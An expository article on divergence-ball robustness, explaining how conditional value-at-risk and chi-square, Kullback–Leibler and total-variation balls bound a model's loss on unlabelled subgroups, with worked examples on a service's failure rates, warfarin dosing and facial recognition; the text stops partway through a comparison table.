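# Divergence-Ball Robustness as a Worst-Case Guarantee over Unknown Subgroups

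## What does it mean to protect subgroups that nobody has labelled?

Divergence-ball robustness is a method in statistics and machine learning for bounding how badly a model performs on any sizeable part of the population it serves, including parts that nobody has identified. Developers usually judge a model by its average performance, but this method uses the model's worst performance across a collection of reweighted versions of the data. For a suitable collection, this worst case is an upper limit on the error of every subgroup above a chosen size. The mathematics comes largely from operations research and finance. Machine-learning researchers began using it in the late 2010s to protect minority users without having to identify them.

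### Averages and minorities

A *loss* is a number that measures how badly the model did on one case. For a drug-dose prediction, it might be the squared difference between the predicted and correct doses. For a pass-or-fail outcome, it is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so the average loss is the failure rate. The *data distribution* P is the probability distribution from which the cases are drawn (informally, the mix of users and inputs that the model handles). Ordinary training aims to minimize the average loss on a sample from P.

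An average weights each group by its size, so a small group can do very badly without changing the average much. Suppose a service has 100,000 users who each make one request. The failure rate is 2% for 90% of them, which gives 1,800 failures, and 20% for the other 10%, which gives 2,000. The overall failure rate is 3.8%. More than half of the failures fall on a tenth of the users, but nobody has recorded who belongs to that tenth, and the operator would see the same 3.8% if every user had the same chance of failure.

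Training on the average does little to correct this. Cutting the majority's failure rate from 2% to 1% lowers the overall rate by 0.9 percentage points, and so does cutting the minority's rate from 20% to 11%. The two improvements therefore count equally towards the training objective. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) use the term "representation disparity" for the combination of a low average loss and a high loss for some small group in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their leading example is speech recognition, where systems with high overall accuracy make many more errors on minority accents.

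*Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) reports a test of the face search software behind the UK's Police National Database, using photographs of 401 people. In 3,914 of the searches, the person was not in the reference database of about 180,000 images, so any match was false. At a match threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false match in 2.7% of these searches. The rate was 3.8% for women and 5.5% for Black subjects, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. An audit that broke the results down by sex and then separately by ethnicity would have found a worst rate of 5.5%, a little over half the rate for Black women.

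The 9.9% figure is based on only 60 women and has a standard error of 2.6 points. The testers chose the 0.8 threshold because differences were visible there; at 0.9 the software returned no false matches. According to the official *Summary* (2025) of the test, trained staff check every potential match by eye, and the Home Office had already bought a replacement algorithm.

### Subgroups as parts of a mixture

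To promise anything about groups that nobody has labelled, one needs a definition of "group" that does not depend on labels. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use the idea of a mixture. A distribution Q is a subgroup of mass α if

P = αQ + (1 − α)Q′

for some remainder distribution Q′. The equation works as a recipe. With probability α, draw a case from Q; otherwise draw it from Q′. If the outcome has the same distribution as a draw from P, then Q is a subgroup of mass α. In the running example Q describes the unrecorded tenth of users, Q′ describes everybody else, and α is 0.1.

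The remainder cannot have negative weight anywhere, so αQ can never exceed P, and Q can give no case more than 1/α times the weight that P gives it. This relative weight is the *density ratio*, dQ/dP. For the unrecorded tenth, it is 10 on members and 0 on everyone else. Conversely, if the density ratio of Q never exceeds 1/α, then (P − αQ)/(1 − α) is a proper distribution and can serve as the remainder. (When α is 1, the only subgroup is P itself.) So Q is a subgroup of mass α exactly when its density ratio is at most 1/α.

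All of this also applies to groups with partial membership. Suppose each case x has a degree of membership w(x) from 0 to 1. The mass of the group is the average of w under P, and the density ratio at x is w(x) divided by that mass. In a group of mass 0.1, a full member has a density ratio of 10 and a half-member has a ratio of 5. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, describe groups this way, by the probability that a case with given inputs and a given outcome belongs. This is an advantage over working from a list of attributes. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) proposes comparing all combinations of listed attributes, but acknowledges that this leaves out partial membership, such as that of a person who identifies as multiracial, and requires dividing continuous attributes such as age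 into bands.

Subgroups can also overlap, because the definition applies to each Q separately. Users over sixty and users with a regional accent can both be subgroups of mass 0.1 even if many people are in both. Larger groups qualify too. If a group makes up 30% of P, a random third of its members makes up 10% of P and has the same distribution as the whole group, so α acts as a *minimum* mass.

### Why the labels are missing

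Often nobody has collected subgroup labels. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that developers of speech recognisers and translation systems tend not to ask for sensitive demographic details, or cannot tell in advance which groups need protection.

The law sometimes restricts asking people which groups they belong to. The FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, guidance from the US agency that insures bank deposits, explains that lenders may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, apart from specified exceptions such as required monitoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allowed more companies to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in AI systems, but only "exceptionally and where strictly necessary". Under its conditions, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), other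 data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The company must also delete the sensitive data when it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so a developer who had labels for one audit may not have them for the next.

The harder case is when many attributes are recorded but the group that suffers is defined by a combination nobody thought to check. Li and colleagues illustrate this with warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies from patient to patient. They compared the errors of the best available dose-prediction model by age, by race, and by the two together. The joint comparison showed large differences between groups that neither age nor race showed alone. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 complete profiles, many of which will have too few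 members for a reliable estimate.

A list of subgroups can also go out of date. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of COVID-19, where new variants, vaccination, prior infection and changes in treatment kept altering which groups of patients mattered clinically. A list written in early 2020 would not have included vaccinated patients with a prior infection.

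### Divergences, balls and worst-case risk

A limit on the density ratio is one way of requiring Q to stay close to P. The general tool is the *f-divergence*. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it as

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[ f(dQ/dP) ],

where E_P means the average under P and f is a convex (bowl-shaped) function with f(1) = 0. If Q is identical to P, the density ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. Since the ratio always averages to 1 under P, convexity ensures that the divergence is never negative. Different choices of f penalise departures from 1 differently.

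The *chi-square divergence* uses f(t) = (t − 1)². For the unrecorded tenth, the density ratio is 10 on a tenth of the cases and 0 on the rest, so the divergence is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9. (Duchi and Namkoong put a factor of one half in front, and would get 4.5.)

A *divergence ball* is the set of all distributions Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, where ρ is the chosen radius. The *worst-case risk* of a model θ is the largest expected loss over the ball:

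R_f(θ; P) = sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; X)] : D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ }.

Here ℓ(θ; X) is the model's loss on a case X, and "sup" can be read as "maximum". If a group's distribution lies in the ball, the group's expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case risk. This protects unlabelled groups because the bound holds even if nobody knows which distribution in the ball is the group's. The ball will usually contain many other distributions, so the bound may be far from tight. Every Q in the ball is a reweighting of P, so cases that never occur under P get no weight under Q, however large the radius.

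One choice of f makes the divergence ball contain exactly the subgroups of mass at least α. Let f be 0 for density ratios between 0 and 1/α, and infinite above that. The divergence is then zero if the ratio stays at or below 1/α, and infinite if it exceeds 1/α on any positive share of cases. Duchi and Namkoong give this construction and identify its worst-case risk as the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over the fraction α of cases with the highest loss.

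### Three promises a developer could make

Suppose the operator of the service wants to promise a failure rate of at most τ = 5%.

The weakest version is a promise about the average: E_P[ℓ(θ; X)] ≤ τ. The service keeps it, with 3.8%.

A guarantee over listed groups requires the expected loss in each group to be at most τ. Whether it helps depends on the list. If the operator lists users by type of phone, and the failing tenth is spread evenly over the types, every listed group has a failure rate of 3.8% and the service passes again. Group DRO, a widely used training method, picks the model with the lowest loss on the worst listed group, so it has no direct control over the loss in a group missing from the list. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any division of the population into groups contains at least one group whose omission has one of two consequences. Either ordinary average-loss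 training is already optimal for the shortened list, so Group DRO need not improve on it, or some model that is optimal for the shortened list does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would. The proof shows only that at least one such group exists, so many omitted groups may come to no harm.

The minimum-mass promise drops the list. For a data distribution P, a fixed model θ, a minimum mass α and a loss limit τ, it reads:

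> For every distribution Q, if P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some number a with α ≤ a ≤ 1 and some distribution Q′, then E_Q[ℓ(θ; X)] ≤ τ.

With α = 0.1 and τ = 5%, the service breaks this promise, because the unrecorded tenth of users is one such Q and its failure rate is 20%. This holds whether or not anyone ever identifies those users.

The model, α and τ are fixed before Q varies, so a single model has to meet the limit on infinitely many subgroups at once. If it fails to meet the limit on one subgroup, it fails the requirement, even if another model would have served that subgroup better. The remainder Q′ has to exist, but nobody has to describe it.

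Someone still has to choose α. Li and colleagues suggest basing the choice on a known group. To cover patients of all races aged 50 or over in the warfarin data, they set α to the share of the smallest such racial group, which is 5%. They also do the reverse, fixing the tolerable loss and finding the smallest α at which the model still meets it.

The minimum-mass promise implies the promise about the average, since P counts as a subgroup of itself with a = 1. It also covers any listed group with at least α of the population, but not smaller ones. A guarantee at α = 0.1 gives no direct assurance to a hospital worried about a condition that affects 1% of its patients, and the hospital would do better to label those patients and check them. The promise also doesn't require equal treatment, since one group could have a failure rate of 1% and another 4.9%. It concerns only the group that fares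 worst, and both Hashimoto and colleagues and Li and colleagues connect it to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours arrangements that do best by the worst-off group.

The same guarantee appears in recent work on AI agents. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which studies the software that surrounds a language model and lets it act, notes that a single limit on conditional value-at-risk bounds the mean for every subgroup whose probability is at least α.

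But "every distribution Q" includes not only groups that share an accent or an age, but also groups that share nothing except that the model failed on them. In the running example, all the failed requests, plus enough successful ones to make up a tenth of the total, form a valid subgroup of mass 0.1 with a failure rate well above 20%. Unless the choice of subgroups is restricted, the worst one always consists of the model's worst cases. Li and colleagues exclude such artificial groups by admitting only subgroups defined by chosen attributes.

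## Why does the worst subgroup equal the average of the worst losses?

In the running example, 3,800 of the 100,000 requests fail. The worst subgroup of mass 0.1 contains all 3,800 failures and 6,200 successes, so its failure rate is 38%. This is also the average loss over the worst tenth of requests, which is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at α = 10%. The two numbers are equal for every loss and every data distribution P, as long as the average loss is finite. The proof also gives a way to compute the worst case without searching through subgroups.

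### From mixtures to a cap on weight

The minimum-mass promise covers every Q that makes up a share a of P, with a somewhere between α and 1. Because the remainder Q′ cannot have negative weight, the density ratio of such a Q is at most 1/a, and so at most 1/α. Conversely, any Q whose density ratio stays at or below 1/α is a subgroup of mass α. (Cases of probability zero make no difference.)

A distribution Q therefore belongs to the family of subgroups exactly when its density ratio r = dQ/dP lies between 0 and 1/α and has an average of 1 under P. The expected loss of a subgroup is E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[rℓ], so finding the worst subgroup means finding an r that maximizes E_P[rℓ] under these two conditions.

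### Filling the highest losses first

Suppose a model has ten equally likely cases with losses 14, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, so that the average loss is 4. Let α be 0.25. Each case has probability 0.1 under P, and the density ratio may go up to 4, so Q can put at most 0.4 on any one case. To make the expected loss as large as possible, put 0.4 on the loss of 14 and 0.4 on the loss of 8. The remaining 0.2 goes on the loss of 5, and the other seven cases get nothing. The expected loss is

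0.4 × 14 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.8.

The average loss over the worst quarter of the ten cases, or two and a half cases, is (14 + 8 + 2.5)/2.5, which is also 9.8.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) derive this solution in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* from a version of the continuous knapsack problem, in which one packs divisible goods into a bag of limited capacity. The best method is greedy, packing the most valuable good first, then the next, and cutting the last one to fit.

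To check that the greedy choice is always best, let q be the loss at which the weight runs out (5 in the example). Write r* for the greedy density ratio and r for any other permitted one, and look at the product (r* − r)(ℓ − q). Where the loss is above q, r* is at its cap, so neither factor is negative. Where the loss is below q, r* is zero, so neither factor is positive. Where the loss equals q, the product is zero. The product is therefore never negative, and neither is its average:

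0 ≤ E_P[(r* − r)(ℓ − q)] = E_P[r*ℓ] − E_P[rℓ].

The terms in q cancel because both ratios average 1. So no permitted r gives a higher expected loss than r*. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proves the result in much this way.

The greedy average is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which finance papers also call expected shortfall or average value-at-risk. Many of these papers label it by 1 − α, so a "95% CVaR" is the average of the worst 5% of losses.

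### A minimum over thresholds

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give a formula for the same quantity that does not require finding the worst cases first:

CVaR_α = min over η of { η + E_P[(ℓ − η)₊]/α }.

Here η is a threshold, and (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss ℓ exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't.

The formula works because every threshold gives an upper bound on the loss of every subgroup. For any permitted Q,

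E_Q[ℓ] = η + E_Q[ℓ − η] ≤ η + E_Q[(ℓ − η)₊] ≤ η + E_P[(ℓ − η)₊]/α.

The first inequality comes from replacing negative differences with zero, and the second comes from the cap on the density ratio. The first is an equality if Q puts no weight on losses below η, and the second is an equality if Q gives every loss above η the full ratio of 1/α. With η = q, the greedy distribution meets both conditions, so the lowest upper bound equals the highest subgroup loss. Minimizing the bound and maximizing the subgroup loss are called dual problems.

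For the ten losses at α = 0.25, the formula gives these bounds:

| Threshold η | Average excess over η | Excess divided by 0.25 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| 14 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 |

The best threshold is 5, the loss at which the weight ran out. Raising η by a small amount δ increases the first term of the formula by δ. Every loss above the threshold now exceeds it by δ less, so the second term shrinks by δ × P(ℓ > η)/α. Raising the threshold therefore lowers the bound as long as more than a share α of cases lies above it, and raises the bound once the share is smaller than α. The bound is lowest at the (1 − α)-quantile of the losses. In the example, 30% of cases lie above a threshold just under 5, and 20% lie above 5.

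Sometimes a range of thresholds is equally good. At α = 0.2, exactly two cases lie above any threshold that is at least 5 and below 8, and every threshold from 5 to 8 inclusive gives a bound of 11, the average of 14 and 8. Acerbi and Tasche show that the best thresholds always form an interval of this kind, which may be a single point.

The quantile, which finance calls value-at-risk, is a poor substitute for the tail average. Rockafellar and Uryasev describe a hedged portfolio of Japanese shares and options that gains at least 205,927 in 95% of scenarios but loses an average of 1,183,040 in the other 5%. The service in the running example has the same problem. Its loss at the 90th percentile is 0 because more than nine requests in ten succeed.

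The formula also simplifies training. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that a developer can minimise the worst-case risk by minimising over the model and the threshold together, instead of searching for the worst distribution for each candidate model. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the joint problem is convex too.

### Ties at the quantile

Rockafellar and Uryasev assume that no single loss value has positive probability, and they leave ties to a later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). Pass-or-fail losses violate this assumption because they take only two values. In the service, 96.2% of requests have a loss of 0, so the quantile at α = 10% is also 0. The operator therefore can't find the average of the worst tenth by averaging the losses on one side of the quantile. Including losses equal to the quantile counts every request and gives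 3.8%, while excluding them counts only failures and gives 100%.

The correct calculation takes all the losses above the quantile q and just enough of the tied ones to make up a share α:

CVaR_α = { E_P[ℓ; ℓ > q] + q × (α − P(ℓ > q)) } / α,

where E_P[ℓ; ℓ > q] means that losses of q or less count as zero. For the service this is (0.038 + 0)/0.1 = 0.38. In the phrase of *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, CVaR "splits the atom" of probability at the quantile. The result is a weighted average of the quantile and the mean of the losses above it, which here is 0.62 × 0 + 0.38 × 1.

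Confusion over ties caused trouble in finance, where several definitions of the tail average agreed for continuous losses but differed for discrete ones. Acerbi and Tasche show that definitions that keep or drop the whole tied block can jump when α changes slightly. CVaR, which splits the block, is continuous in α.

For a pass-or-fail loss with failure rate p, the CVaR is p/α, or 1 if α is smaller than p. More generally, setting η = 0 in the threshold formula shows that the CVaR of a non-negative loss is at most the average loss divided by α. It equals this bound when all of the loss occurs in a share α of the cases.

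### The same set as a Rényi ball

The subgroups of mass at least α also form a ball in a well-known family of divergences. The Rényi divergence of order k is

D_k(Q‖P) = log( E_P[(dQ/dP)^k] ) / (k − 1).

A higher power gives large density ratios more influence on the average. As k grows without limit, the divergence tends to the logarithm of the largest ratio (again ignoring cases of probability zero). A density ratio is therefore at most 1/α exactly when the divergence of infinite order is at most log(1/α). Duchi and Namkoong use this to describe the subgroups of mass at least α as the infinite-order Rényi ball of radius log(1/α).

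For α = 0.1, the radius is log 10, or about 2.3 in natural logarithms. The unrecorded tenth of users has a ratio of 10 on its members, so it lies exactly on the boundary. A second distribution gives 1% of the cases 20 times their usual weight and spreads the remaining 80% of its weight evenly over everyone else. Its chi-square divergence is about 3.6, well below the unrecorded tenth's 9. But its infinite-order divergence is log 20, about 3.0, so it lies outside the ball and counts as a subgroup of mass 5% but not 10%. A divergence that averages over all the ratios, as chi-square does, can therefore rank two distributions in the opposite order, so its balls contain a different collection of groups.

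### From the average to the worst case

At α = 1 the only permitted distribution is P, and CVaR is the ordinary average loss. As α falls, the cap on the density ratio rises and more distributions qualify, so CVaR never decreases. For the ten losses, CVaR is 4 at α = 1, 6.8 at α = 0.5 and 9.8 at α = 0.25. At α = 0.1 and below it stays at 14, because a permitted distribution can put all its weight on the case with the largest loss.

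As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the *essential supremum* of the loss, the lowest level that the loss exceeds with probability zero. This is the worst case over almost all inputs, so an input on which the model fails completely has no effect if P never produces that input or anything like it.

Park, Ranjan and Stellato (2026), in *Data-Driven Analysis of First-Order Methods via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use this scale to study numerical algorithms, for which textbooks usually give either average or worst-case guarantees. In one result, as gradient descent runs for more steps on randomly drawn quadratic problems, the CVaR of the remaining error at any fixed α approaches the average error divided by α. No non-negative loss with that average can have a higher CVaR, so almost all the remaining error must be concentrated in an ever smaller share of the problems. The falling average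 therefore becomes a less accurate measure of the error on the hard problems.

If losses are unbounded, the essential supremum can be infinite for every model and so cannot rank them. The model chosen as α approaches zero may still be sensible. Duchi and Namkoong analyse a population of several groups, each with data normally distributed around its own centre. The developer must choose one point for everyone, and the loss is half the squared distance from that point to the observation. At α = 1, the best choice is the average of the centres, weighted by group size. As α approaches zero, the best choice moves to the point whose greatest distance to any centre is as small as possible, and finding it doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. With 90% of people in a group centred at 0 and 10% in a group centred at 10, the choice would move from 1 to 5.

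### What is exact and what is only a bound

CVaR at level α is the largest expected loss over all subgroups of mass at least α. For any particular one of these subgroups, it is only an upper limit. For example, the unrecorded tenth of users has a failure rate of 20%, while the limit at α = 10% is 38%.

The chain of inequalities behind the threshold formula shows where the difference comes from. With η at the quantile,

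CVaR_α − E_Q[ℓ] = E_Q[(η − ℓ)₊] + E_P[(1/α − r)(ℓ − η)₊].

The first term measures how much weight the group puts on losses below the quantile, and how far below they are. The second measures the high losses that the group leaves out or includes at less than full weight. In the service the quantile is 0 and no loss is below it, so the first term is zero. The second term comes from the majority's 1,800 failures, which are 1.8% of all requests. Each could have had a density ratio of 10 but has a ratio of 0 in the real group, so the term is 10 × 0.018 = 0.18, which accounts for the whole gap of 18 percentage points.

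A group of mass exactly α therefore reaches the bound only if it contains every case with a loss above the quantile and no case with a loss below it. It doesn't matter which of the cases tied at the quantile it contains. In the running example, the unrecorded tenth would have to account for all 3,800 failures. A group larger than α cannot give any case the full ratio of 1/α, so it can reach the bound only if there are no losses above the quantile. For example, if 20% of a service's requests fail and those requests make up one group, both the bound at α = 10% and the group's failure rate are 100%. If an operator knows that a group makes up at least 20% of users, the CVaR at 20% is a valid limit for that group and is often lower than the CVaR at 10%. It is 19% in the running example.

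The equality can also fail if a subgroup must be a set of whole cases. At α = 0.25, the worst subgroup of the ten losses included the loss of 5 at half weight. A group of whole cases needs three members to make up at least a quarter of the population, and the worst such group has an average loss of 9 instead of 9.8. The gap can be much larger. An example in Acerbi and Tasche resembles a bond that becomes worthless in one of three possible states. If that state and one other have probability 4% each, and α is 5%, the worst event made of whole states has an average loss of 50% of the bond's value, while the CVaR is 80%.

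Acerbi and Tasche prove that this gap vanishes when losses vary continuously. It also vanishes if one can subdivide the cases, for instance by attaching an irrelevant random number to each and splitting by that number. The gap doesn't arise in the running example, because 10,000 whole requests are exactly a tenth of the total.

### Reading the curve backwards

An operator who can say what loss is tolerable, but not how small a group to protect, can use the curve in reverse. Fix a limit τ and find the smallest mass at which the worst subgroup still meets it:

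α* = inf { α : CVaR_α ≤ τ }.

Li and colleagues call α* a certificate of robustness. They define it for subgroups based on chosen attributes, but the definition also works for all subgroups. Because CVaR never increases with α, the model meets the limit τ for every subgroup larger than α*. No α is large enough if the average loss is above τ, and every α works if no loss is above τ.

The service's overall failure rate is 3.8%, so its worst failure rate at mass α is 0.038/α whenever α is at least 3.8%. With τ = 5%, α* is 0.038/0.05 = 76%, so the operator can guarantee a failure rate of at most 5% only for subgroups that contain at least 76% of requests. By the standard of Li and colleagues, such a model is brittle even for majority subgroups. If the operator tolerates a 20% failure rate, α* falls to 19%.

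One can compute α* directly. A mass α is acceptable if some threshold η makes η + E_P[(ℓ − η)₊]/α no larger than τ. Solving this for α gives

α* = min over η < τ of E_P[(ℓ − η)₊]/(τ − η),

provided the average loss is below τ and some losses are above it. For the ten losses with τ = 10, the best threshold is again 5, and α* = 1.2/5 = 0.24. As a check, the worst 2.4 cases have an average loss of (14 + 8 + 0.4 × 5)/2.4 = 10.

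Risk analysts call this quantity the buffered probability of exceedance. According to *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018), Rockafellar and Royset proposed inverting CVaR in this way. The paper illustrates its use with a fund whose losses must not exceed the $1 million in assets that it can sell quickly. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to pension saving and treats the two measures as inverses, so that fixing one determines the other. This holds wherever the curve is strictly falling, but on a flat stretch, such as the one at 14 for the ten losses, many values of α share the same CVaR.

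The buffered probability, α*, differs from the plain share of cases whose loss exceeds τ. Only one of the ten losses is above 10, so the plain share is 10%, while α* is 24%. *Buffered environmental contours* (2019), which uses the buffered probability in engineering design, notes that it is the more conservative of the two. The buffered probability also depends on how large the worst losses are. If the loss of 14 were 30, the plain share would still be 10%, but the worst half of the cases would average exactly 10, so α* would rise to 50%.

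A group smaller than α* has no guarantee, but its results may still be acceptable. With τ = 20%, the service is certified only for groups that make at least 19% of requests. The unrecorded tenth is too small to be covered, but its 20% failure rate is just within the limit. An α* estimated from a sample also has sampling error, so an operator needs to allow some margin before promising anything based on it.

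## What do chi-square, Kullback–Leibler and other divergence balls guarantee?

The set of distributions behind CVaR contains only the subgroups of mass at least α. Many published methods instead use a ball defined by another divergence, most often chi-square. Such a ball gives the same guarantee for these subgroups if its radius is large enough to contain them all. But it then also contains other distributions, so its worst-case risk is never lower than CVaR and is usually higher. In the running example, the unrecorded tenth of users has a failure rate of 20%. At α = 10%, the limit on a subgroup's failure rate is 38% with CVaR, about 61% with chi-square, 84% with Kullback–Leibler and 94% with total variation.

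### The smallest radius that covers every subgroup

Take any subgroup Q of mass at least α. Its density ratio r lies between 0 and 1/α everywhere, so r is a weighted average of those two endpoints, with weight αr on 1/α and weight 1 − αr on 0. Since f is convex, its value at r is at most the same weighted average of its values at the endpoints:

f(r) ≤ αr f(1/α) + (1 − αr) f(0).

The ratio averages 1 under P, so averaging both sides gives

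D_f(Q‖P) ≤ α f(1/α) + (1 − α) f(0).

A group that contains exactly a share α of the cases, with each case either fully in or fully out, has a density ratio of 1/α on its members and 0 elsewhere. Its divergence equals the right-hand side, which is therefore the smallest radius that covers every subgroup, or the *covering radius*. *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (Binette, 2018) treats a more general problem, finding the largest possible f-divergence when the total variation distance and the extremes of the density ratio are limited.

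For chi-square, f(0) is 1 and f(1/α) is (1/α − 1)², so the covering radius simplifies to 1/α − 1. At α = 10% the radius is 9, which is the divergence of the unrecorded subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* uses f(t) = t log t, with f(0) = 0, and equals the average log density ratio under Q. Its covering radius is log(1/α), or 2.30 at α = 10%.

*Total variation* uses f(t) = |t − 1|/2, and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to the same event. Its covering radius is 1 − α, or 0.9. (*The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization* (2026) leaves out the half, so its radii run from 0 to 2 and the covering radius would be 1.8.)

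Some divergences have no covering radius. For example, when f(t) = −log t + t − 1, f(0) is infinite, so any group that excludes a positive share of the population is infinitely far from P. A ball of any finite radius therefore excludes the unrecorded tenth.

An all-or-nothing group of mass m has a divergence equal to the covering radius for m, which decreases as m increases for the three divergences above. At the covering radius for α, each of the three balls therefore contains exactly the all-or-nothing groups with mass at least α. The balls differ only in which unevenly weighted distributions they contain.

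### One formula for a family of balls

Duchi and Namkoong work with the Cressie–Read family of divergences, which has one member for each power k. For k above 1,

f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

Because the density ratio r averages 1 under P, the divergence equals (E_P[r^k] − 1)/(k(k − 1)), so a bound on the divergence also bounds the average of r^k. Setting k = 2 gives half the chi-square divergence, and letting k approach 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

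Duchi and Namkoong show that the worst-case risk over a ball of radius ρ is

R_k = min over η of { η + c_k(ρ) × E_P[(ℓ − η)₊^k*]^(1/k*) },

where k* = k/(k − 1) and c_k(ρ) = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k). As in the formula for CVaR, η is a threshold and only losses above it count, but the excess now enters through its k*-th power.

One half of the proof is short. For any Q in the ball and any η,

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ η + E_P[r(ℓ − η)₊] ≤ η + E_P[r^k]^(1/k) × E_P[(ℓ − η)₊^k*]^(1/k*).

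The second step uses Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product by a product of averaged powers. The limit on the divergence caps the first factor, E_P[r^k]^(1/k), at c_k(ρ). So every threshold gives an upper bound on the loss under every distribution in the ball.

At the covering radius the constant becomes much simpler. An all-or-nothing group of mass α has a k-th power average of α × (1/α)^k = α^(1−k), and so c_k is α^((1−k)/k) = α^(−1/k*). The formula becomes

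R_k = min over η of { η + ( E_P[(ℓ − η)₊^k*] / α )^(1/k*) }.

As k grows without limit, k* falls to 1 and this turns into the formula for CVaR.

Pichler and Schlotter (2018), who write the level as 1 − α, reach the same constant through Rényi divergences in *Entropy Based Risk Measures*. An all-or-nothing group of mass α has a Rényi divergence of log(1/α) at every positive order, so the same radius works for all of them. They prove that, at this radius, the worst-case risk never decreases as the order decreases. It equals CVaR at infinite order, the chi-square worst case at order 2 and the Kullback–Leibler worst case at order 1, and it approaches the essential supremum of the loss as the order approaches 0.

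The balls rank this way because their worst distributions weight large losses differently. Pichler and Schlotter give the worst distribution's density ratio as proportional to (ℓ − η)₊^(k*−1), where ℓ is the loss and η is a threshold. For CVaR the exponent is 0, so every loss above the threshold gets the same weight. For chi-square it is 1, so a loss's weight is proportional to how far it exceeds the threshold. As k approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit.

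### Chi-square and the variance of the loss

The chi-square bound has a form that needs only two summary statistics. Write μ for the average loss under P. Since r − 1 averages zero,

E_Q[ℓ] − μ = E_P[(r − 1)(ℓ − μ)] ≤ √(E_P[(r − 1)²] × variance of ℓ),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The first factor under the root is the chi-square divergence, so at the covering radius every distribution in the ball satisfies

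E_Q[ℓ] ≤ μ + √((1/α − 1) × variance of ℓ).

The service has an average loss of 0.038 and a variance of 0.038 × 0.962, or about 0.0366, so its standard deviation is about 0.191. The bound is 0.038 + 3 × 0.191, or about 61%.

This expression equals the worst-case risk only if the distribution that attains it has no negative weights. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves that it is exact for non-negative losses when the radius is at most the variance divided by the squared mean. (The paper uses the halved divergence.) For the service, this limit is about 25, well above the radius of 9. The ten losses used earlier (14, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0) have mean 4 and variance 16, so the limit is 1, while the covering radius at α = 25% is 3. The variance formula gives 10.93, the true worst case from the threshold formula is 10.77, and CVaR is 9.8.

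### Kullback–Leibler and the entropic value-at-risk

In finance, the worst-case risk over the Kullback–Leibler ball of radius log(1/α) is known as the *entropic value-at-risk*. It has its own one-parameter formula:

EVaR_α = min over t > 0 of { log E_P[e^(tℓ)] + log(1/α) } / t.

*Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid, 2012) introduced this risk measure and a wider class of "g-entropic" risk measures that contains CVaR. The paper starts from the Chernoff inequality, which limits the share of cases with a loss of at least a to e^(−ta) × E_P[e^(tℓ)], for any t > 0. Setting that limit equal to α and solving for a gives the expression inside the minimum. Each t therefore gives an upper bound on the (1 − α)-quantile of the loss, and the entropic value-at-risk is the lowest of these bounds. It is also an upper bound on CVaR.

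*Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) describes the worst distribution as an exponential tilt, in which the density ratio is proportional to e^(tℓ). For the service at α = 10%, this tilt gives each failed request about 130 times the weight of a successful one, so failures make up 84% of the total weight. The corresponding ratio for chi-square is about 40.

Such rapid growth can make the bound infinite. Duchi and Namkoong note that the Kullback–Leibler risk is finite only if the loss has a moment generating function, meaning that the average of e^(tℓ) is finite for some positive t. A lognormal loss has a finite mean and variance, but this average is infinite for every t > 0. For such a loss, the Kullback–Leibler ball gives no guarantee at any positive radius, while CVaR and the chi-square bound stay finite.

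### What the larger balls let in

Total variation is the easiest case to picture. A distribution at distance 1 − α from P can take that much probability away from the cases with the lowest losses and put all of it on the very worst ones. The worst-case risk is therefore

(1 − α) × (essential supremum of the loss) + α × CVaR_α.

At α = 10%, this bound gives the worst possible loss a weight of 0.9. For the service, the bound is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.38, or about 94%. If losses have no upper limit, the bound is infinite.

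The last column of the table shows the most weight that a distribution in each set can put on a chosen 100 of the service's 100,000 requests (0.1% of the data).

| Set of distributions | Covering radius | Service, α = 10% | Ten losses, α = 25% | Most weight on 100 requests, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroups of mass α or more (CVaR) | – | 38% | 9.8 | 1% |
| Chi-square ball | 1/α − 1 | 61% | 10.8 | 10% |
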